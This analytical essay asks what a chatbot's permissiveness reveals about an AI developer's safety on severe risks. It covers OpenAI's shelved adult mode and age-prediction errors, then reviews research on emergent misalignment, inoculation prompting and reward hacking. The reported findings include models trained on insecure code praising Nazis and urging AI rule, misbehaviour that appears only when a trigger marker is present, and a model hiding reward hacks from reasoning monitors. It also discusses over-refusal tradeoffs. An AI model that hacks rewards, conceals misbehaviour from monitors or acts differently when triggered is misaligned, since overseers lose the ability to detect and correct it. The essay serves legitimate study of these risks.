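OpenAI has a detailed content policy and the second-highest score, but its staff have also struggled to get a warning acted on. Testing whether ChatGPT will write sexual content would not have revealed this weakness. The Future of Life Institute describes a case in which staff reportedly recommended telling Canadian police about a user who seemed likely to harm others. The company allegedly rejected the recommendation and only banned the account. The user opened a second one, continued planning, and became the suspect in a shooting eight months after the ban. Altman apologized and promised to make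 it easier to refer cases to the police.

High scores don't show that a developer's safety is adequate either. Anthropic came first with a C+. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

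The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. In some cases, a pause now depends on what competitors do. The four companies have different content policies but moved in the same direction, which suggests that competition influenced them more than content policy did.

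### How much a permissive chatbot should change an estimate

Despite these exceptions, permissiveness can still be useful evidence, even if it is often misleading, as long as it is more common among companies with weak safety practices than among others. The larger the difference, the more useful it is.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 30 of every 100 developers handle severe risks badly. Of those 30, 18 (60%) have unusually permissive chatbots, compared with 21 (30%) of the other 70. That makes 39 developers with permissive chatbots, 18 of which handle severe risks badly. Someone who learns only that a company's chatbot is permissive should therefore raise their estimate that the company handles severe risks badly from 30% to 46%.

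Now suppose that 18 of the 30 weak developers publish no tests for dangerous capabilities, compared with 7 of the 70 sound ones. Weak developers are then six times as likely to publish no tests. Of the 25 developers that publish none, 18 are weak, so the estimate rises to 72%.

Bayes' theorem is easiest to apply using odds. The starting odds of weakness are 30 to 70. Multiplying the first number by two gives 60 to 70, or 46%, and multiplying it by six gives 180 to 70, or 72%. The starting estimate also matters. If only 10% of developers were weak, a permissive chatbot would raise the estimate to 18% using the multiplier of two.

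The multiplier should depend on the kind of permissiveness. A company that offers erotica to verified adults after studying the effects may be no more likely to be weak than one that refuses, in which case the multiplier is one and the estimate stays at 30%. The multiplier should be higher if a chatbot keeps producing material its developer has promised to block, because the developer is failing to control its product.

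Permissiveness and unpublished tests should not be counted as fully separate evidence if they have the same cause. At a company like xAI, both might result from one owner's dislike of safety measures. If the two signs were independent, a company with both would have an 84% chance of being weak. If they share a cause, permissiveness adds less to what is already known from the unpublished tests, and the estimate should be between 72% and 84%.

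Estimates of how a developer handles severe risks should also change when its practices do. Anyone who concluded in July 2025 that xAI was probably weak on severe risks because it had published no tests needed to reconsider once it published some. They could then ask what xAI had tested and what would happen if a model failed. The lack of test results on AI research and the non-binding thresholds were still good reasons for concern, and neither depended on what Grok would say about Hitler or sex.

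## What the adult mode decision shows about OpenAI's safety process

OpenAI's plan for an adult mode, which would have let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, is a useful test of the company's safety process. People inside and outside OpenAI objected to the plan before launch, and some asked for specific evidence. The company eventually stopped, but it is less clear whether the objections were the reason.

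### From announcement to indefinite hold

Altman announced the plan in a post on 14 October 2025 and promised the feature for that December. OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on well-being hours earlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal, Altman gave staff no warning of the post, and the timing frustrated some of them.

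OpenAI missed the December date. At a briefing that month, an executive said the feature would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* (2026). In early March the company postponed it again without setting a new date. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as the chatbot's intelligence and personality. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes more of the statement, in which the spokesperson said the company still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time."

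On 26 March, OpenAI confirmed that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it first wanted long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachments, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date but that OpenAI had not canceled the idea.

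### Who objected, and what they asked for

Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, had dealt with the same problem in 2021. An OpenAI customer ran a text-based role-playing game on its models, and many of the stories turned into sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abductions. Either the player or the AI could start them. One analysis found that more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly lewd. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models. Adler said that users' intense attachment to chatbots was the problem more than the erotica, and that OpenAI had no good way to manage it.

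Adler told this story in a New York Times essay in late October 2025, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. Altman had said that OpenAI had "mitigated" the mental health problems linked to ChatGPT, and Adler replied that the company "should prove it." He suggested regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, like the safety data that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish. He doubted OpenAI's assurances because earlier that year it had released and then withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions, and later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Adler said that such a test costs less than $10 in computing power.

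OpenAI did publish some evidence that week. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also released figures on how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking or psychosis, but Adler pointed out that it gave no earlier figures for comparison. The improvement in replies is good news, but it doesn't show whether fewer users were coming to harm, or what would happen once the chatbot could also act as a sexual partner.

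OpenAI briefed its new council on adult mode in January 2026. All eight members opposed the plan, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access adult mode. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach." The company had already told the council that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns. It could do so because the council's role was only to advise. When OpenAI set up the council, it wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make."

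Some employees worried that users would become compulsive, seek increasingly extreme material, or neglect their real relationships. Others questioned whether an erotic chatbot fit the company's mission of benefiting humanity. According to Tech Edition's *OpenAI abandons plans for adult chatbot amid internal and investor concerns*, one senior employee resigned over the plan, telling the Financial Times that AI shouldn't replace friends or family.

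Engineers also found it harder than expected to get the models to produce sexual content reliably, because OpenAI had trained them to avoid it. When the engineers trained the models on sexual material, the models also generated illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI planned to allow only text at first, without erotic images, voice or video, but that would not have solved this problem.

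Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors objected on commercial grounds and couldn't see why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside."

Adler made the clearest request for evidence of all these people. OpenAI did not publish the proof he wanted before the planned launch, apart from the figures it had already released. In March, however, the company said it would study the effects before deciding, and so accepted Adler's argument that the evidence should come before the product.

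### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led OpenAI's product policy team, told colleagues that she opposed adult mode. The team writes the rules and safeguards for how people may use OpenAI's products. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed 'Adult Mode' for alleged discrimination* (2026), she was concerned about users' well-being and child safety. OpenAI fired her in January 2026, after a leave of absence.

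OpenAI and Beiermeister disagree about why she left, according to statements reported by Futurism. OpenAI says she discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, and denies that her departure was related to concerns she had raised. Beiermeister told The Wall Street Journal that the discrimination allegation was "absolutely false."

The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. The timing is suspicious because she lost her job the same month the advisers also objected, but an executive can oppose a product and also mistreat a colleague. It would help to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, and whether OpenAI had treated similar complaints the same way. Companies rarely publish such details, often for good privacy reasons.

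The dismissal could discourage dissent even if OpenAI was right to fire her. Most employees would have known little more about it than outsiders did. They saw that a senior critic of a project announced by the chief executive was gone, and some may have decided it was safer to keep quiet. But reports in March still described staff who questioned the plan.

### Age prediction and its two kinds of error

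Adult mode depended on telling adults from minors. In January 2026, OpenAI began using software that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The estimate is based on the user's stated age, how old the account is, when the person is active and how they use the chatbot (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026).

The software can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor. The Wall Street Journal reported that at one point the software classed about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate about 12 million of them would get the adult version of ChatGPT. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10%, apparently for users of all ages. OpenAI's January announcement gave no error rate.

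This kind of software usually produces a probability, and the company chooses how sure it must be before treating someone as an adult. A stricter cutoff lets fewer minors through but classifies more adults as minors. The table shows the tradeoff for a million teenagers and nine million adults. The 12% comes from the Journal's report, and the other error rates are made up.

| | Looser cutoff | Stricter cutoff |
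|---|---|---|
| Share of teenagers treated as adults | 12% | 4% |
| Teenagers treated as adults | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of adults treated as teenagers | 5% | 15% |
| Adults treated as teenagers | 450,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Teenagers correctly identified | 880,000 | 960,000 |

With the stricter cutoff, adults would outnumber teenagers in the teenage version, because there are so many more adults overall that even a modest error rate among them affects a lot of people.

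Adults who are given the teenage version by mistake can correct this by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the images within seven days and OpenAI never receives them. Adults who get the teenage version have a reason to complain, and some did soon after the rollout. A 15-year-old who gets the adult version may be happy with it and is unlikely to complain, so a company that relied on complaints would mostly hear about the less dangerous error.

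The 12% figure doesn't show exactly how many minors would have reached erotica. Many would never have asked for it, but those who wanted it would have had a reason to imitate an adult, so the software might have missed them at a higher rate than average. The number would also have depended on what OpenAI meant by "verified." If OpenAI had required every adult mode user to pass an identity check, a mistaken prediction wouldn't have been enough to let a minor in, but The Next Web's account suggests that OpenAI planned to rely on prediction.

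### How the protections for minors performed later

OpenAI shelved adult mode but kept using age prediction. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study tools that it turns on automatically for users it believes are under 18. The rules go well beyond banning erotica. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it, or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their accounts to a child's can also receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

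Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August, and it repeated the tests after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. On 7 October it rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but that other protections failed and some had become worse since the launch. ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the cases in which it should have referred a teenager to crisis support, and it fell below the institute's 95% standard on three of the five most serious harms.

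The parental alerts were also unreliable. On more than a dozen new accounts, testers talked openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders, and no alert reached the linked parent. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reports that one tester posed as a 13-year-old and discussed self-harm for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. Fowler works with the institute. The institute takes money from AI companies, including some whose products it rates, but says it has full control over its findings.

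Age prediction did no better. OpenAI says it automatically moves users into the teenage version if they give an age from 13 to 17. But when testers registered as adults and then told ChatGPT they were 13, it acknowledged this but never switched their accounts, even after many days. Real teenagers might be easier to detect because they use their accounts for longer and leave more clues, but the system shouldn't need many clues when users state their age directly.

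OpenAI changes its models often, so the institute's comparison before and after the launch can't establish for certain that the new mode caused the declines, though the failures matter to a teenager in crisis whatever their cause.

OpenAI has begun to publish its own tests of how its models treat minors, covering self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted goods. In September it said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, applied the limits for under-18s more consistently than an earlier model. OpenAI's system card for two other models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), came out on the same day as Common Sense Media's rating and has a section on users under 18. These tests are a step toward the regular reporting that Adler asked for. But they score the model's replies to difficult prompts, so a model could do well even if the surrounding software put a teenager in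 the adult version or failed to alert a parent.

Some of ChatGPT's protections worked, such as refusing sexual roleplay, but others failed, such as recognizing a teenager in crisis. Testing only whether it would write erotica for a teenager would have made it look safer than it was.

Shelving adult mode also did little to address users' attachment to chatbots, because people were already forming such attachments without it. When OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, in 2025, some users complained that they had lost friends and romantic partners, and almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep the model.

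### A working brake, a business decision or a warning

The Next Web suggested that lawsuits, investors and internal dissent were starting to work as a "corrective mechanism" at OpenAI, though it questioned whether they would work only in the most visible crises. The suggestion has some merit, because Altman had publicly promised the feature, which made withdrawing it embarrassing, and OpenAI still withdrew it before it harmed any user. If the same mechanism worked for a dangerous capability, the company would hold back a model when its staff couldn't show that the safeguards were good enough, even after announcing a launch date.

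The council's unanimous opposition had no visible effect in January. In a good safety process, a company can overrule its advisers, who may be wrong, but it has to give them a serious answer, and none of the reports describes one. In early March OpenAI still intended to release the feature. By 26 March it had shelved the plan, and its explanation for not releasing it had changed from other priorities to the need for research. The reports mention no new finding about harm to users in those three weeks.

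Commercial reasons explain the timing better. In the same week, OpenAI said it was closing Sora, its video app, and investors reportedly wanted it to concentrate on a "super app" combining ChatGPT with coding tools. It also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had just listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. An erotic chatbot would have increased that risk while bringing in little revenue.

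Commercial pressure may also have led OpenAI to plan the adult mode. Altman reportedly suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. In *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, Nolan (2025) quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who said that OpenAI had probably seen "a strong demand signal from users" and might be trying to win customers from companion apps such as Replika. OpenAI could have weighed the plan the same way in October and in March, and reached different decisions because the drawbacks had become clearer.

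If that is what happened, the case is less reassuring about severe risks. Investors had little to lose when OpenAI gave up erotica, but they are funding its most capable models and would lose a lot if it held one back. Fear of lawsuits and scandal would still encourage some caution. But OpenAI's legal trouble over ChatGPT came after people had died, and a company needs to take precautions against a biological attack before anyone is harmed.

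The treatment of dissent is a separate concern that could be serious even if internal checks worked this time. If staff concluded from Beiermeister's dismissal that opposing a favored project could end their careers, an engineer who was unsure about a worrying test result for a dangerous capability might not mention it, and executives would approve the launch without knowing about it. But this concern depends on a disputed account of one dismissal, so it is a reason to look for other cases rather than a finding about OpenAI.

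These explanations could all be true. Technical trouble may have delayed the launch, staff and advisers may have used the time to make their case, and investors may have settled the matter. Outsiders can't easily tell the explanations apart, because a company with an excellent safety process and one that cared only about its reputation could both have dropped adult mode by March. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle a severe risk.

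### How a decision about a dangerous capability differs

OpenAI has written rules for severe risks but had no such rules for adult mode. In September 2026 it decided that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this meant the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company had warned earlier that Astra might reach this level, then gathered more evidence. The framework required stronger safeguards once Astra was designated Critical.

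OpenAI published no comparable threshold for adult mode, such as the largest share of minors it would accept misclassifying as adults. Its handling of the plan is therefore weak evidence of whether it follows its written rules on severe risks. It is more relevant to how OpenAI makes the judgments those rules leave open, including whether a safeguard is strong enough and how much weight to give an expert's concerns.

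Adult mode was also an optional feature, so OpenAI could drop it and keep selling the rest of ChatGPT. A dangerous capability usually comes with a general improvement in the model. The skill that lets Astra find security flaws for attackers also helps people fix them, so OpenAI couldn't remove the danger by leaving out a feature. It had to restrict how people used the model or delay the whole product, and either would be a far bigger sacrifice than giving up erotica.

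## Does training a model to refuse more or less change how safe it is?

When OpenAI's engineers trained models on sexual material for adult mode, the models also generated illegal scenarios, which the company had not intended. If training on one kind of content often affects how a model handles others, a company that loosens its rules on erotica or swearing could unintentionally make its model less safe on weapons or human oversight.

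In the ideal experiment, researchers would train one of two copies of a leading model to write erotica and slurs, then test how readily each copy helps with pathogens and resists human control. None of the best-known experiments does exactly this, but several are close enough to be useful.

### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence of spillover comes from an experiment with computer code, first released in February 2025 and described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming tasks in which a user asked for ordinary code and the reply contained a security hole, with no warning. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the retrained model did so more than 80% of the time on similar tasks it had not seen.

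The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used another model to score the answers for harm and discarded incoherent ones. On a selected set of questions, the retrained model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original gave none. The harmful answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and a suggestion that a user fed up with their husband hire a hitman. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

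Other groups have produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports it in a small model, OLMo 3 7B, after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. After the career training, misaligned answers spread widely but were most common on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to what the model had learned, and less common on questions about everyday relationships.

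Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. These models did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain the misalignment. The researchers hypothesize that the assistant's apparent intent matters, since inserting a flaw without telling the user implies malice that is absent when the user asks for it.

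Models trained not to refuse harmful requests complied with them but did not show the same broad misalignment as the insecure-code models. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, but they gave harmful answers to innocent questions. A tester who only counted refusals would have rated the insecure-code models as safer.

OpenAI's researchers got a similar result with a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a misalignment score of 7% for this version, from a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. When trained on incorrect answers, it became broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the ordinary version did. But Betley and colleagues say the same study found a stronger effect in models without safety training, so it is unclear whether refusal training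 gives a little protection or none.

None of this makes it safe to release a model that refuses nothing. If it can produce instructions for growing a pathogen, anyone who asks can get them. But the danger then comes from the person asking, and a company can also guard against that person with filters and account bans.

The size of the effect also depends on the training method. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) describes tests of LoRA, which trains a limited number of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. Misalignment was highest with a moderate number of added parameters. The rates from these experiments may therefore not apply to a company that trains its models differently.

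### Swearing, toilet humor and odd tastes

Unlike insecure code or bad medical advice, much of what a permissive chatbot writes can't hurt people, so experiments on text that is merely crude or odd are more relevant. Few such experiments exist, and some are hobby projects.

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* compares two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, one trained on crude answers and the other on polite ones. To produce the crude answers, an AI model rewrote about 2,000 factual answers on Wikipedia topics with frequent swearing but the same facts. Automated checks removed rewrites that were hostile to the reader.

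The swearing model became ruder and less coherent. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often suggested radical but not malicious policies, such as a global minimum wage or extreme redistribution of wealth. The AI judge scored many harmless replies as badly misaligned, apparently because they contained swear words, and it remained biased even after the author told it to ignore tone. The author therefore read the 75 worst-rated replies. Most were what one might expect from a person who swears a lot, but 10 were clearly malicious. The polite model produced no clearly malicious replies.

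If researchers compare strict and permissive chatbots using a judge that is biased against profanity, the permissive ones will look more dangerous than they are.

*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes an even simpler experiment that took an afternoon. Its author trained GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 200 accurate answers about excrement (for example, that there might be dog poo on a pavement). The model then occasionally gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as encouraging a user to mix household cleaning products. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiment, commented that even harmless extra training can produce misaligned answers to these questions 1–2% of the time. The author then trained a comparison model on normal answers, and it gave fewer harmful replies. But the crude answers were further from what the model would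 usually write, so training on them changed it more, which may explain the difference.

Training a model on unpopular tastes can have the same effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular preferences in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, while one trained on popular preferences did not.

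| Extra training | Model | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code the user didn't ask for | GPT-4o | 20% |
| Insecure code the user didn't ask for | GPT-4.1 | About 50% |
| Insecure code the user asked for | GPT-4.1 | Near zero on the standard questions |
| Facts rewritten with swearing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mostly rude but harmless, with a few malicious replies |
| Accurate answers about excrement | GPT-4.1 nano | Rare, but more than after normal answers |

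Training on crude text seems to do much less damage than training on hidden sabotage. However, the crude-text experiments used small models, and Betley and colleagues found that weaker models hardly showed the effect even when trained on insecure code, so the same crude text might do more damage to a leading model.

One explanation for these results is that a model learns what a normal AI assistant sounds like, and training it to sound different weakens the whole character, including the good behavior. If so, training a model to swear may affect its other behavior partly because companies have trained their models so firmly against swearing. A model whose developer had always treated swearing as normal among adults might not show the effect, though these experiments didn't test that.

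These experiments didn't test erotica either. The plan for the profanity experiment was to start with sexually explicit text, but many of the most promising models did not reliably refuse to write it, so training them to comply would not have changed much. The experiment also didn't measure whether the model became more willing to help with weapons, which matters most for severe risks.

### Breaking a rule and having permission

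A training method called inoculation prompting is also based on the finding that insecure code can be harmless to learn from when it is requested. Developers add an instruction to produce the behavior they don't want to the training examples, train the model on them, and remove the instruction before anyone uses the model.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training on these answers taught the model both habits. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. Their explanation is that a model changes most when it predicts the training text poorly. The instruction made the Spanish easy to predict, so training on it changed the model little. Similarly, telling a model during training that it was a malicious,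 evil assistant greatly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code, and even on unpopular tastes.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. They trained a small model only on programs that pass the one visible test and fail on everything else. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model still became better at solving the problems properly than it had been before training.

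They also trained a model on toxic but persuasive Reddit replies. Four of the five instructions that asked for nastiness made the finished model less nasty. But the method is sensitive to wording. In a test of flattery, an instruction to "respond as if" the user's answer is correct was much less effective than one to "behave as if" it is.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking had led to wider misbehavior in its own models, and that this happened much less when the company told the model that hacking was acceptable. This is stronger evidence than the smaller studies provide, because Anthropic used the kind of training it uses for its products, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment* that Anthropic has since begun giving models this permission in its product training.

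These experiments suggest that breaking a rule may affect a chatbot differently from doing something its developer openly allows. A chatbot that writes erotica because its rules permit it for verified adults is like the model whose user asked for insecure code. But if a company's rules forbid encouraging emotional dependence while its training rewards replies that keep people talking, the chatbot is learning to break its rules, and that habit may be more likely to spread to its other behavior. A company that wants a permissive product would probably do better to say so in its rules and training instructions than to keep a strict policy and reward violations of it. The experiments were mostly about code, so this inference could be wrong for erotica.

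Training a model on insecure code can cause some misalignment even when the user gives a legitimate reason for wanting the code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The model behaved well on the standard questions, but when the researchers worded a question like the training requests, mentioning class materials and legitimate purposes, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4o was 0.3%.

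Dubiński and colleagues also tested models trained on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. These models sometimes gave misaligned answers even under harmless instructions, especially often when told to "tell it like it is" and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. The same instructions caused no such problem in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code. xAI blamed nearly identical instructions for Grok's posts praising Hitler. The test results support Ian Bicking's suspicion that a line in the system prompt couldn't fully explain Grok's behavior, though they don't show what else was wrong with Grok.

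An instruction that forbids a behavior can have the same effect as one that permits it. In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Some of the resulting models later claimed to be Hitler even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

Researchers have found ways to reduce the remaining misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, then repeated the original training instruction. The model gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time when trained on another model's replies, compared with 11.6% when trained on its own. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding a small set of clean examples so that the model's good behavior carries over to other settings.

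Hidden misbehavior is a particular concern for a feature like an adult mode. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on bad medical advice paired with a formatting marker. They gave harmful answers when the marker was present and behaved well otherwise. If training on adult conversations taught a model to misbehave, it might likewise do so only in those conversations. Other users would be protected, but a developer who tested only the default version for severe risks wouldn't find the problem. The developer should repeat those tests with the adult setting switched on.

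### Whether caution spreads too

Anthropic has the opposite worry, that training a model to be too careful could also have wider effects. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company wants its chatbot to behave, says that even narrow training "often has broad effects" on a model's understanding of who it is. Its example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even in unusual cases where that wouldn't help the person. Claude might learn from this that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs.

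If that's right, some content restrictions could make a model less safe. A habit of self-protection that is annoying in a conversation about grief would be dangerous when the model needed to report its own serious mistake.

Askell and colleagues present this claim as their "present understanding" and cite no study for it. Research on emergent misalignment supports part of the claim. Narrow training can affect a model's behavior more broadly, and what a reply implies about the assistant seems to matter. But the models in those experiments learned harmful, crude or eccentric replies, not overcautious ones. A direct test would train one copy of a model on needlessly defensive replies and another on good replies to the same questions, then check which was more likely to hide its errors. Until someone runs it, the claim about caution is a reasonable guess. Anthropic also has a commercial reason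 to find the claim attractive, because customers dislike unhelpful chatbots.

The guess doesn't support loosening rules on weapons. Askell and colleagues favor firm rules where mistakes are so serious that predictability matters most. In other cases they prefer good judgment, and they try to explain the rules they set. Like permission, an explanation may help by changing what following the rule implies about the model. If a developer openly says that its chatbot declines to write erotica for business reasons, the chatbot has less reason to learn that sex is shameful or that its users are children.

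### What refusals share inside a model

The common-cause argument holds that a chatbot's rudeness and its unreliable weapons rules come from the same lack of control. This is more plausible if a model uses the same internal mechanism for every refusal. Researchers investigate this by looking for patterns in the model's internal activity, called directions. Betley and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single direction could control whether a model declined harmful requests. If a model relies on that direction to refuse requests for both insults and weapons advice, damaging the direction would weaken both refusals.

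But a model also has to recognize which requests to refuse. In the comments on the toilet humor experiment, one person cited research that found separate directions inside models for harmfulness and refusal. A company might therefore be able to teach a model that erotica is acceptable for adults without weakening its ability to refuse other requests. Training that rewards the model for complying with everything would be more likely to damage that ability.

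Emergent misalignment seems to involve different mechanisms. OpenAI's researchers found a "toxic persona" feature that grew stronger when they trained models on material such as insecure code, and then became active in unrelated conversations. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models trained on different harmful datasets develop the same internal direction for misalignment. A model can learn to give bad advice on only one subject, but general misalignment is a more stable and efficient way to fit the training data. Experts in a survey had failed to predict that the misbehavior would spread.

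*megasilverfist's shortform*, a later post by the person who ran the profanity experiment, reports at least two misalignment directions and several distinct clusters of misaligned models. If this holds up, teaching a model to swear may move it toward a vulgar character rather than the malicious one that insecure code produces. The post is short and preliminary, and it seems to conflict with the finding of a single shared direction.

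### Refusing too much and refusing too little

If a developer can only adjust how readily a model refuses, fewer refusals of harmless questions will usually mean more answers to dangerous ones. Better methods can reduce both kinds of error at once.

One approach is what OpenAI calls safe completions, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI used to train models mainly to decide whether to answer a request or refuse it. With safe completions, it trains them to give the most helpful answer that stays within its safety rules. For example, a student who asks how a virus infects cells can get the biology without the laboratory steps that would help an attacker. The suggestive version of the train story works in much the same way, since the user gets a story without the explicit part.

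Developers can also use a separate filter for each dangerous subject, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. When the company cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%, it may have improved the filter or merely loosened it.

The answer depends on how many dangerous questions the filter still catches. Suppose Anthropic's old filter diverted 1,000 questions, 10 of them dangerous, and the new one diverts 150. The new filter is better if those 150 include all 10 dangerous questions. If they include only two, Anthropic has mostly traded wrongly diverted harmless questions for missed dangerous ones.

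Google also handles these subjects separately. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the model's alignment in a different section from how well its cybersecurity and chemical and biological safeguards resist attack. Google Cloud lists a version called "Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive," which suggests that Google, like Anthropic, can relax its cybersecurity rules for some customers without relaxing its others.

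A separate weapons filter still works if content training weakens the model's own refusals, but it offers much less protection against a misaligned model. An agent that secretly sabotages code or disables its monitoring may never write anything about weapons, so the filter may not catch it. A company worried that content training affects other behavior also needs to test how the model acts when nobody has asked it for anything harmful.

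### When suppression hides a problem

Critics of content restrictions have argued that blocking bad outputs gives false assurance, because the model stays the same while outsiders can no longer see the problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. Google accidentally tested something similar in a small training run, not part of any production model, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning.

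Cheng (2026) quotes Google's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of the model's hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Undisclosed hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and disclosed hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

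Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google stopped applying the penalty to the reasoning, so the penalty was probably the cause. This is only one small experiment, but it is good evidence that punishing a model for what it writes can hide misbehavior without stopping it. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

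However, Google's result is a poor argument for letting chatbots abuse people, because reasoning differs from most chatbot content. A model's written plan to cheat on a test is evidence of a separate harm, the cheating, whereas a chatbot's insult is harmful in itself. A company that trains its chatbot not to write slurs has therefore prevented something bad, even if the training hasn't changed anything else about the model.

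The argument against training away a reply is stronger when the reply reveals something about the model. If a chatbot tells a user that it cut corners on a task, the developer should find out why before training it not to say so.

Dubiński and colleagues tested more directly whether training on good chat replies can hide misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 22.3% when the researchers asked for answers formatted as computer code, so a developer who ran only the standard test would have missed almost all of the problem.

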